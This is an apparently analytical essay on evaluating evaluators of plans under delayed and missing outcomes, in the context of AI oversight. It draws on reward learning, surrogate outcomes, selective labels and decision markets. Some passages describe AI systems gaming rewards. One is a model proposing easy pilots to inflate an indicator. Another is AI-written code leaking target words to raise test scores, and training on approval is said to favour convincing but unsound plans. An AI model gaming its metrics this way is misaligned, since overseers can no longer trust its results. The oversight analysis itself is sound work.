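Suppose the laboratory carried out every plan, including those the evaluator rejected, could tell which were sound, and found that she had approved 25% of the unsound ones. If each new model writes slightly more convincing plans, and her false approval rate rises by five percentage points per generation, the rate for the current model, four generations later, is 45%. The laboratory can't correct for the rise because it has no results yet from the later models.

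The evaluator changes too. For example, she may have started using an AI assistant, which Jain and colleagues found can make people more or less accurate. The laboratory could ask her to judge last year's plans again without telling her how they turned out. That would update the measurement for the evaluator but not for the model, and she might now know things that nobody knew when the plans were written.

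Judging plans by early results can be worse than waiting. Suppose 100 plans start in January, 30 fail within six months, and the other 70 run until December, when 60 succeed and 10 fail. At the end of June the laboratory has 30 results, all of them failures, although the final failure rate will be 40%. Early results can also look too good if benefits appear quickly and harms appear late.

Meanwhile, an evaluator's blind spot goes uncorrected. At ten plans a week, she will approve about 500 before the first year-long plan finishes.

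### Scoring a plan by what it is expected to do

Training an AI system runs into the same delay. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so a reward that arrives decades later is almost useless. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this problem early on. In his example, a developer who cares only about human happiness might still want an AI agent to help with basic science, because the research could one day improve cancer treatment. In principle, the developer could base the agent's reward on the happiness that eventually results. But Christiano argued that no agent can learn to handle arbitrarily distant consequences this way, and asked readers to imagine training one over a 40-year horizon.

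His answer was to score actions by their estimated future value instead of waiting. An overseer predicts what an action will lead to, judges how good that would be, and gives the agent its reward straight away. She can let the action run for a short time first and use what she sees. For a year-long research plan, she might look at the first month's data and then score the whole plan. In symbols, the reward for an action a is

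R(a) = Ê[V | a, early results],

where V is the eventual value and Ê is the overseer's estimate of its average.

Such estimates can be very noisy. In Christiano's example, an overseer estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee, estimates the same without the coffee, and subtracts. The errors in the two estimates would be much larger than any effect of the coffee. Christiano therefore suggested asking the overseer which of two actions is better, hoping that errors common to both would cancel out. But the agent can rarely take both actions, so the overseer will usually have early results for only one.

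Christiano saw no other real approach to long horizons, but he acknowledged that an agent trained on the overseer's predictions can't learn better long-term judgement than those predictions contain. He hoped to get around this by training systems to reason well over short periods, which people can oversee, and then letting them reason for longer. Until something like that works, the reward is a foresight rating, and training on it optimises for approval. The value of that training depends on how well the ratings predict results.

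### Research ideas before and after the work

The best direct evidence comes from Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took research ideas that experts had already rated, had other researchers carry them out, and asked a new group of experts to rate the finished projects. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, and their authors had been told to keep them feasible within three months.

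Forty-three researchers each carried out one idea. They named the topics they preferred and then received a random idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and handed in their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then wrote 181 reviews without knowing which ideas came from the AI.

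| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas at first scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up lower on all of them. Their effectiveness score fell by almost 1.9 points, while the human ideas' score hardly changed. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025 after correcting for testing several measures at once.

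The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is much weaker. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. When the researchers averaged the reviews of each idea, which left 43 data points, none of the final differences was significant. So the AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ones, but they may not have been worse.

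The early scores also ranked the ideas poorly, which is harder to correct than a uniform drop. If every AI idea lost 1.9 points, a laboratory could subtract 1.9 from its reviewers' predictions and still pick out the best ideas. But the correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended, if anything, to end up among the less exciting (a correlation of −0.32).

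These correlations are imprecise because they come from so few ideas. With 24 AI ideas, the true correlation could be 0.5 even though the estimate is 0.17. Different people also wrote the early and late reviews, and disagreement between reviewers would weaken the correlation even if the early reviews had predicted the results quite well.

### What the first reviewers missed

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject to find out why the scores had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote that the outcome was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out" but still had to give a score. After the experiments, almost all the reviewers considered how well the method had performed. They also paid much more attention to weak experiments, missing comparisons with earlier methods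 and heavy computing requirements.

A more careful reader could have found some of the faults in advance. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist, and another on two datasets that lacked the information it needed. For six AI ideas, and none of the human ones, the participants replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. An early reviewer had praised one of these ideas for its plan to use native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking human evaluation. Leaving out the six ideas did not change the main result.

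Other faults appeared only when somebody ran the experiment. An AI idea for making models more empathetic turned out to be little better than a basic prompt that asked for empathy.

The final scores still came from human reviewers, who had seen experimental results and so were rating in hindsight. But they were rating a short paper after a few months of work, so the scores don't measure its influence on the field years later. Bad writing could also have lowered the score of a good idea. Reviewers gave projects based on AI and human ideas similar marks for code quality and for following the original idea, so careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to explain the gap. Of the 66 people who took on an idea, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons.

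Nobody had trained the AI agent to win over these reviewers, yet its ideas still looked better than they turned out to be. The study can't show how much larger that gap would be with such training. The ideas were also much smaller in scope than a year-long research programme, and the results may not carry over to other fields.

Delay affected the project too. One AI idea proposed experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the participant who carried it out used newer models. Across the 43 projects, participants made 22 changes to the models used. The agent's own model is also now out of date, so the fall may be larger or smaller for ideas from current models.

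### Follow-ups in 2026

The follow-up studies from 2026 test related questions and do not repeat the experiment. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed most of the wait by having AI models write the code for each idea and run it automatically. They chose two problems with quick, numerical results: training a small language model faster and improving a model's accuracy in mathematics. In the first, each training run took 25 minutes.

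A search that used these results as feedback over several rounds of ideas raised the mathematics accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a class of Stanford students (68.8%). It also cut the time to train the small model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. When the researchers used the results as a reward to train a model to propose ideas, the average idea improved but the best one did not, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

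This improves on asking reviewers to guess. It works because a computer can carry out the whole plan in less than an hour, so it would help little with plans that depend on growing tissue for nine months or seeing how customers behave over a year.

Another way to avoid the wait is to set the test at a past date. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had two AI systems propose research ideas as if it were June 2023, then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it resembled a paper that was widely cited or appeared at a leading conference. An AI judge gave the two systems almost the same average rating (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10), but against the later papers, the system that had searched the literature scored 2.5 times as high as the one that had not. Among its ideas, those the judge considered more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29).

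That last result partly follows from the method. An original idea is less likely to resemble anybody else's paper, and an idea that nobody pursued scores zero however good it was. The model behind both systems also had training data up to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict, so it may have seen some of the papers. The study is decent evidence that AI judges overlook something, but nobody carried out the ideas.

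In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026), a small model wrote research ideas and also judged them. It rated none of the raw ideas as strong. After it rewrote some of them in more detail, 22 to 24 per run counted as strong and distinct from one another. Zhang says these ratings are no substitute for carrying out the ideas. The more detailed proposals may well be better, but we can't tell how much better from the rise in ratings.

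*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no results to confirm this.

### Early signs of a late result

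A laboratory can measure something that appears sooner instead of waiting for the final outcome. Medical researchers call this a *surrogate outcome*. In a cancer trial, it would take years to find out whether patients live longer, so researchers may measure whether a tumour shrinks.

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989: once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, the *Prentice criterion* is

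P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Suppose a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart. Among patients whose tumours have shrunk equally, those on the drug will die sooner than those on another treatment, so knowing the treatment still helps to predict survival, and the criterion fails. But tumour size might be a good surrogate for a drug without that side effect. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* makes the general point that a marker can meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another.

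*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guide for planning clinical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. They are hard to apply partly because a single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Smaller school classes, for example, might raise pupils' later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure.

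Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measures into one prediction. Their method uses two sets of data. An experiment records who received the treatment and what happened early on, while a separate set of records links the same early measures to final outcomes. The researchers use those records to estimate the *surrogate index*,

μ(s) = E[Y | S = s],

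which is the average final outcome for people with early results s. They then compare the average index of the treated group with that of the control group. The full method also adjusts for people's characteristics before the treatment.

A laboratory could try this with research plans. Suppose its records show that each extra successful pilot experiment by month three is associated with 0.5 more findings by the end of the year, and each extra completed dataset with one more. In a randomised comparison, the new plan produces four more successful pilots than the alternative but one fewer dataset. The index predicts a gain of 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 1 finding. The laboratory gets this estimate nine months before the year ends, but still needs a comparison group to produce it.

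Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term outcomes from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them from early results there and records from three other sites. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment. The standard error was also 35% smaller, because the index leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the training.

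The result depends on two assumptions besides a fair experiment. The early measures must capture the programme's whole effect on the outcome, as in Prentice's criterion, and they must predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues call the second assumption *comparability*. Nobody can test either assumption until the experiment's final outcomes are known. The researchers could check them here because others had already waited nine years for those outcomes.

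They suggest building a library of early measures that have worked in past studies, so that future job-training programmes could rely on the same six quarters. That seems sensible for closely similar programmes, but the library would have no obvious match for a novel research plan.

### How a reward can spoil an indicator

An early indicator can stop working when people or AI systems start optimizing for it. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advertisement also gets clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, so an analyst who relied on the old relationship would overestimate sales.

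Website companies have met the same problem. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. One participant described how users' activity after seven days might predict their activity after 60 days in past experiments. A team could then raise the seven-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days, and that figure would no longer predict activity after 60 days.

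Training an AI system on an indicator can make the indicator less reliable without anybody intending it. Suppose the laboratory rewards a model for plans that produce successful pilots. Scientists used to run pilots to find out whether an idea worked, so a success was informative. But the model can earn more reward by proposing pilots that are almost certain to succeed. If its next plan produces 12 extra successes, the index predicts six extra findings, but there may be none. The laboratory's old records were accurate, but they no longer apply because they came from plans that nobody had optimised for pilot results.

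Using more indicators helps. For example, clickbait is easier to detect if the analyst also measures how long people stay on the website. But if the developer adds that measure to the reward, training will favour whatever raises both clicks and time on the website.

Even a quick and objective test needs safeguards against misleading scores. While developing their automated system, Si and colleagues found several times that an AI-written change gave the small language model access to the words it was supposed to predict, which would raise its test score without making it better at predicting text. They had to fix the evaluation so that such changes no longer raised the score.

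Choosing the right early measure also matters when no AI system is involved. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the researchers could not distinguish estimates from a surrogate index after the first month from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing approach.

### When it is enough to check later

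There is a good case for collecting delayed results despite these problems, because much that is hard to check today will be easy to check in six months. By July, readers of a strategy memo written in January can see which of its predictions came true. Once customers use code that looked fine to a reviewer, it either works or causes faults. AI developers already get some of this information when users return with follow-up questions or complaints, and they could get more by having the model ask users six weeks later how its advice worked out.

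There is some evidence from online platforms that short waits are often enough. The experts at the workshop agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

The exceptions can take much longer to appear. Facebook showed a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality content. After one month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Companies tend to stop experiments early when they see very large effects, especially obviously bad ones, so those that run for a long time are not a representative sample. The workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, although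 even a few can show whether an early measure is trustworthy.

Delayed checking works best for plans that are short, common and do little harm if they fail, like moving a button on a web page. If a new model comes out every three months, results that take six months will be for a model two generations old. But a company that tries hundreds of small marketing plans every month can track how results change from one model to the next and estimate the trend. It should follow up on a random sample of plans rather than rely on complaints, because people whose plans went well may never report back.

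Even in July, the reader of the strategy memo won't know whether another strategy would have earned more. Some plans have no clear result even after two years. For example, experts may still disagree about whether an agenda for AI safety research was a good one, so waiting may not settle the question.

Other plans would produce a clear result, but the first failure would do too much harm. A plan to remove the controls that stop a powerful AI system from acting without permission might fail within a day, and the laboratory might not be able to undo the damage. Christiano described such rare, high-stakes decisions as a hard case, because a system has to learn from very few examples. He suggested using simulations to catch obvious mistakes, but thought nobody really knew how to solve the problem.

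Even if failures are independent and easy to recognise, a laboratory would need to carry out about 300 approved plans without a single disaster to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them end in disaster. If the true rate were 1%, it should expect three disasters in 300 plans. It could instead test the evaluator on less dangerous plans and assume that it is just as accurate on the dangerous ones. This is the comparability assumption again, and the only direct way to test it would be to carry out the dangerous plans.

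## Estimating what rejected plans would have done

Even if the laboratory waits for every approved plan to finish and labels each one correctly, it can't calculate the false approval rate, because it doesn't know how many of the rejected plans were unsound.

Let a be the share of plans that the evaluator approves, d the failure share of approvals, and r the share of rejected plans that are unsound. Approved unsound plans then make up a × d of the whole pile, and rejected unsound plans make up (1 − a) × r, so

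false approval rate = ad / (ad + (1 − a)r).

The laboratory can work out a from its files and d from its results, but it has no data on r. In the running example of 1,000 plans, a is 0.5 and d is 0.2. The evaluator's record depends heavily on what the 500 rejected plans would have done:

| Unsound share of rejected plans (r) | False approval rate | Share of sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 44% |
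| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% | 67% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 100% |

All four rows fit the laboratory's records equally well. In the last row, the evaluator approves every sound plan and stops five unsound plans out of six. In the 20% row, she approves half of the sound plans and half of the unsound ones, which is no better than chance. In the first row, she does worse than chance. Collecting more approved plans would give a more precise value of d, but the false approval rate could still be anywhere from 16.7% to 100%.

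The range is narrower for an evaluator who rejects few plans. If she approved 95% of plans with the same failure share, her false approval rate would be between 79% and 100%. If she approved only 5%, it could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Institutions usually want strict evaluators where mistakes do serious harm, but a strict evaluator's false approval rate is the hardest to estimate from the results of the plans she approves.

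### Bail decisions and medical tests

Courts have the same gap in their records. When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and their colleagues formalised this as the selective labels problem in 2017. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains how the problem affects a model trained on such records. The developer wants P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for a person with recorded features X. But the model learns P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means the judge released the person. It therefore estimates the risk of people whom a judge considered safe enough to release.

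Medical researchers have known about an older form of the problem, *verification bias*, since at least 1983, when Colin Begg and Robert Greenes wrote about it. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis in only some patients, chosen partly by the result of the test being evaluated.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a blood test is positive for 80 of them. Doctors order a biopsy for everyone with a positive result but for only one in ten of the others. The biopsies confirm all 80 cases that the blood test caught and, on average, 2 of the 20 that it missed. Someone who looked only at the biopsy results would conclude that the blood test catches 80 cases out of 82, or 98%, when it actually catches 80%.

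The doctors can correct this error if they chose the one in ten at random. Each missed case they found then stands for ten, so they can estimate that the blood test missed 20 cases.

### Carrying out some rejected plans

The laboratory can do the same with rejected plans. Suppose it draws 25 of the 500 at random, carries them out, and finds that 15 are unsound. Its estimate of r is then 60%, which gives a false approval rate of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 25%. The 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 39% to 79%, so the false approval rate is probably between about 20% and 34%, treating d as exact. If the laboratory carried out 100 rejected plans and found 60 unsound, that range would narrow to about 22% to 29%.

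The 25 plans have to be chosen at random. If the evaluator picked them herself, she might pick the ones she had nearly approved, which are probably better than the rest. Hiding her verdicts from the staff would also help, because they might put less effort into a plan they knew she had rejected. The experiment has a drawback, since 15 of the plans do worse than the alternative. But the other 10 do better on average, and the laboratory would otherwise have missed them.

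A more serious difficulty is that one result rarely shows whether a plan was sound. Suppose, as before, that sound plans fail 20% of the time and unsound ones 50%. If 15 of the 25 plans are unsound, 9 or 10 will fail on average. A laboratory that knew both failure rates could estimate r from the number of failures, but the confidence interval would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, and the false approval rate would be nearly as uncertain as before. The laboratory would have to carry out about 270 of the rejected plans, more than half of the total, to estimate r as precisely as 25 perfect labels would allow.

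So random execution suits institutions with many short, cheap plans, such as a company testing small changes to its website. For year-long research plans, it could easily cost more than the mistakes it uncovers.

### Letting approved plans stand in for rejected ones

A method that takes fewer resources uses only the approved plans but gives some of them more weight. Suppose half of the 1,000 plans include a pilot study, and the evaluator approves 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each approved plan with a pilot then represents 1/0.8, or 1.25, plans of its kind, and each approved plan without one represents 1/0.2, or 5. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*.

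| Kind of plan | Approved | Unsound among approved | Weight | Estimated unsound in the whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pilot | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Without a pilot | 100 | 60 | 5 | 300 |

The method estimates that 350 plans are unsound. The evaluator approved 100 of these, so her estimated false approval rate is 29%. The true rate in the running example is 25%, because 400 plans are unsound. The method misses 50 of them because it assumes that, among plans of the same kind, the rejected ones are no worse than the approved ones. This means assuming that the evaluator notices nothing beyond whether a plan has a pilot, even though the purpose is to find out how good she is. The method will therefore make a perceptive evaluator look worse than she is.

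Unrecorded information can cause much larger errors. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied three AI models that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The models learned from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among such patients, the models ranked a person who later needed a procedure to restore blood flow above one who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked a person who had a serious cardiovascular event within 30 days above one who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

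Some of that fall may come from the change of outcome, which the researchers had to make because nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries. But Schubert and colleagues show with a simulation that selection alone can reverse a prediction. Doctors sometimes order the examination for a patient with a normal-looking ECG because of symptoms or blood tests that the model isn't given. Such patients are often ill, so a model trained only on examined patients may treat a normal ECG as a sign of illness.

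The same thing could happen with plans. An evaluator might approve a thinly written plan only when she knows the team behind it is excellent. The approved thin plans would then do well, and an analyst who didn't know about the teams would conclude that the rejected thin plans would have done well too.

Weighting also requires every kind of plan to have some chance of approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many human decisions. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so the records may contain no similar defendants who went free. If the chance of release is zero, the weight is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

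Their own solution is to trust experts where they are consistent. If experts almost never approve a certain kind of case, the method records the experts' prediction as the true outcome. The researchers tried this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline. They knew the outcome only if a call worker had decided to investigate. They also made a partly artificial version of the data in which every confident decision not to investigate was correct. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the others, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

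That method is reasonable for training a model to imitate good judgement, but it can't test the judgement itself. If the laboratory recorded all 500 rejected plans as unsound, r would be 100% and the evaluator's false approval rate would be 16.7%, the lowest possible given her approvals.

### Lenient and strict evaluators

Some evaluators approve plans more readily than others. If an institution assigns plans to evaluators at random, it can use this difference to help estimate what rejected plans would have done. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their colleagues used disagreement between human decision-makers in a similar way to check algorithms' predictions.

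Suppose a more lenient evaluator receives another 1,000 plans from the same source and approves 800, of which 250 are unsound. Her 1,000 plans then include at least 250 unsound ones, and at most 450 if all 200 she rejected were unsound. Because the plans were assigned randomly, the stricter evaluator's 1,000 should include about the same number. The stricter evaluator approved 100 unsound plans, so her false approval rate is between 100/450 and 100/250, or 22% and 40%. This range is much narrower than 16.7% to 100%, and it requires no assumption about how either evaluator reaches her verdicts.

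The laboratory has to carry out 1,300 plans to learn this. It could instruct an AI evaluator to be as lenient as it liked, but the extra approvals would provide information only if somebody carried out those plans. The method also provides no outcomes for plans that even the lenient evaluator rejects.

### What a range can settle

A wide range is sometimes enough for a decision. If an institution requires a false approval rate below 10%, the evaluator in the running example fails this requirement whatever the rejected plans would have done. If we assume only that the rejected plans were, on average, no better than the approved ones, the top of the range falls from 100% to 50%.

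Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this kind of reasoning to algorithms that inform decisions about bail, credit and health care. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes use the available records to prove that an algorithm is worse than it needs to be. They can then construct one that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. To get an exact answer instead of a range, they need the same two conditions as weighting: the recorded features must account for the selection, and every kind of case must have a real chance of producing an outcome.

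### Asking experts to fill the gap

Experts could also estimate what the rejected plans would have done. Doctors have tried this for patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If the hospital withdraws life support and the patient dies, nobody can tell whether the patient would have recovered.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or another fatal complication had prevented anyone from observing the outcome of interest. Three to five experts had estimated each of these patients' chances of waking up and surviving to leave hospital if treatment had continued.

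The researchers treated the estimates as imperfect evidence rather than ground truth. They found that models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give substantially different probabilities for the other patients. Adjusting their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. An analyst therefore can't choose the best model for patients with unknown outcomes based only on its accuracy for patients with known ones.

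If experts judged 350 of the 500 rejected plans to be unsound, r would be 70% and the false approval rate 22%. But their judgements are foresight ratings, like the evaluator's. Suppose the experts and the evaluator both distrust an unfamiliar method that works well. The experts will label many sound rejected plans as unsound, which makes r too high and the evaluator's false approval rate too low. The laboratory could check the experts' accuracy by asking them to judge approved plans without seeing the results and counting how often they are right, although they might be less accurate on rejected plans.

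### Plans too dangerous to try

Random execution is the most trustworthy of these methods, but an institution can't use it for the plans that would do the most harm if approved. For example, nobody should disable a laboratory's safety systems just to improve an estimate of r. Researchers can sometimes run a rejected plan in a copy of a software environment, but no such copy exists for the laboratory.

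Suppose 105 of the 1,000 plans could do severe and irreversible damage. The evaluator approves five of them, one of which proves unsound, and rejects the other 100. The sample of 25 rejected plans has to come from the harmless ones, so it can't include any of these 100. Her false approval rate for the dangerous plans could therefore be anywhere from 1% (1/101), if all 100 rejected plans were unsound, to 100%, if none were.

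The true rate is probably near the bottom of that range. If at least half of the rejected dangerous plans were unsound, the rate is no more than 2%, but the laboratory has no way to test that assumption. The estimate is also based on only five approvals, and it would have roughly doubled if one more of them had been unsound.

The other methods don't provide the missing evidence either. If every evaluator rejects plans to disable the safety systems, there is no lenient evaluator to learn from and no approved plan of that kind to give extra weight. The institution could rely on expert guesses or on the evaluator's record with harmless plans, but both require a judgement that it can't check against results.

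### Paying for honest forecasts

An institution could ask its evaluator for forecasts instead of verdicts. She would state how likely each option was to succeed, and the institution would choose the option with the better forecast and pay her for accuracy. For ordinary events, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, it could use a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, a forecaster maximises her expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes. One example is the quadratic rule,

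S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σp²,

where p(ω) is the probability she gave to what happened, and Σp² is the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. If she gives rain a 70% chance, she scores 0.82 when it rains and 0.02 when it doesn't.

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people forecast the result of each available action before somebody chooses one. He suggested scoring only the forecasts for the chosen action and canceling the rest. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this scoring rule can reward forecasters for lying.

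In their example, a company has to choose between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will pay her according to how much she improves the forecast for the option it chooses. If she reports her beliefs, it will choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she hasn't changed that forecast. If she falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company will choose solar. Her correction to the solar forecast then earns her an expected 2/9 of a point, and the company ends up with the option she considers worse.

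No scoring rule can solve this problem if the company never takes some of the actions. Two experts might agree about everything except an action the company won't take. Their honest reports would differ, but both would expect the same score from any given report, so the rule can't make each of them prefer to report honestly. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already found in 2010 that a rule for choosing the action without randomness can't always make honesty the best policy for a single expert.

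This matters for plans because a low forecast can prevent anyone from checking it. If an evaluator gives a plan a 10% chance of success and the laboratory rejects it, she will never lose money for being wrong.

The repair is to choose at random some of the time. The decision-maker gives each action a chance greater than zero and divides the score by that chance. If φ is the chance of taking action a, and S is the score that the forecaster expects if the decision-maker takes it, the contribution of that action to her expected payment is

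φ × (S / φ) = S.

Her expected score is therefore the same as if the company had tried every action and scored every forecast. Suppose the energy company takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10%. An honest forecaster now expects 0.22 points. If she lied about wind, she would still earn 0.22 for the solar correction, but she would expect to lose 0.32 for the false wind forecast, for a total of −0.10.

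Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that forecasters don't need to know the exact chance of each action being taken, as long as they trust that every action has some chance. The company can make the chance of taking a bad-looking action very small, but if that chance is 1%, it must multiply the score by 100 when it takes the action, so payments become erratic and potentially very large. If the company never carries out dangerous plans, it can't use this method to reward honest forecasts about them.

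Some alternatives avoid the random choice. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can ask a single expert to recommend a plan and pay her according to how well it turns out. This gives the expert a reason to recommend the best plan, but the laboratory learns little about the plans it rejects. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), Wang and Pfeiffer suggest scoring forecasters on how well they predict a separate piece of evidence about the options, such as the decision-maker's private information. This works only if the evidence is related to how good the options are.

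*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more forecasters compete, with one forecaster's gain equal to the others' loss. The decision-maker can then always take the best action. But forecasts for the other actions don't affect anyone's score, so forecasters gain nothing by making them accurate. The competition would therefore help a laboratory choose a plan but not estimate r.

### Testing an evaluator against a rival

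An institution that can't measure its evaluator's false approval rate might settle for knowing whether she is better informed than somebody else. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies whether an observer can learn this about a decision-maker by seeing only the results of the options she chose. An adviser also names an option each time. One of the two has all the other's information and some more, and the observer has to work out which. In the main example, the decision-maker is a government and the adviser is the opposition, whose policies the country never tries.

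The observer can fail even if the adviser and the decision-maker are both honest. In one example, a project pays 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, while declining it pays 2, so it is worth accepting if its chance of success is above 50%. Out of 300 such projects, both would accept 100, of which 80 succeed, and both would decline another 100. The adviser would accept the last 100, but the decision-maker declines them.

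Of those 100 projects, 80 would have succeeded if the adviser is better informed, but only 40 if the decision-maker is. The observer's records look the same either way, however many projects they cover.

Babichenko then supposes that both parties care only about winning the comparison. He focuses on *scoring tests*, which give each round a number based on the two choices and the visible result, and average the numbers. If the two parties choose simultaneously, one such test identifies the better-informed party in the long run. It rewards the decision-maker for matching the adviser's choice and the adviser for avoiding a match. The size of the reward depends on the result.

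This test gives the decision-maker a reason to choose badly. Suppose everyone knows that one option has a benefit of 9 and the other a benefit of 1. The penalty for a mismatch is nine times as large if she picks the better option, so her best strategy is to pick it only 10% of the time. Babichenko proves that no scoring test with two options can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the benefit that the decision-maker could have achieved, and she could guarantee half by tossing a coin.

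The result is worse if one party sees the other's choice before responding, as critics of a decision usually do. No scoring test can then identify the better-informed party in general. For decisions to accept or reject a risky project, a test exists if the adviser goes first. It scores the adviser on whether his advice was right, leaving out the rounds in which the decision-maker rejects the project. But if the decision-maker goes first, no scoring test works. The adviser may know that she has rejected a good project, but he can't prove it because nobody will see its result.

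Some of these limits apply only to scoring tests. When both parties choose simultaneously, an observer can run the comparison in increasingly rare rounds and reward good results in the others. This identifies the better-informed party almost certainly, without reducing the long-run benefit. But Babichenko shows that when the decision-maker goes first, no reasonably well-behaved test can both identify the better-informed party and encourage the best decisions.

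The observer's prospects improve if both parties must forecast the result of whatever the decision-maker chooses. The observer can then compare the forecasts with what happened and pick the party with the smaller average squared error. Babichenko concludes that the public should ask decision-makers to predict the consequences of their actions, since those predictions can be checked against the results.

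Even so, forecasts about accepted projects may not reveal what an adviser knows about rejected ones. In the version of the 300-project example where the adviser is better informed, all of the adviser's extra knowledge is about projects that the decision-maker declined. Both would give the 100 accepted projects an 80% chance of success, so their errors would be equal and a tie-breaking rule would have to decide between them.

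Comparing two evaluators is much easier if each of them decides on some of the plans. A laboratory could assign each new plan at random to one evaluator and carry out whichever she chose, the plan or the alternative. It could then compare the average results under each evaluator without labelling any plan as sound or unsound. With enough plans to average out luck, the laboratory would learn which evaluator to keep, but not how often either approves an unsound plan. During the trial, it would also bear the consequences of any plans the worse evaluator approved.

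## Running a sandwiching study on plans

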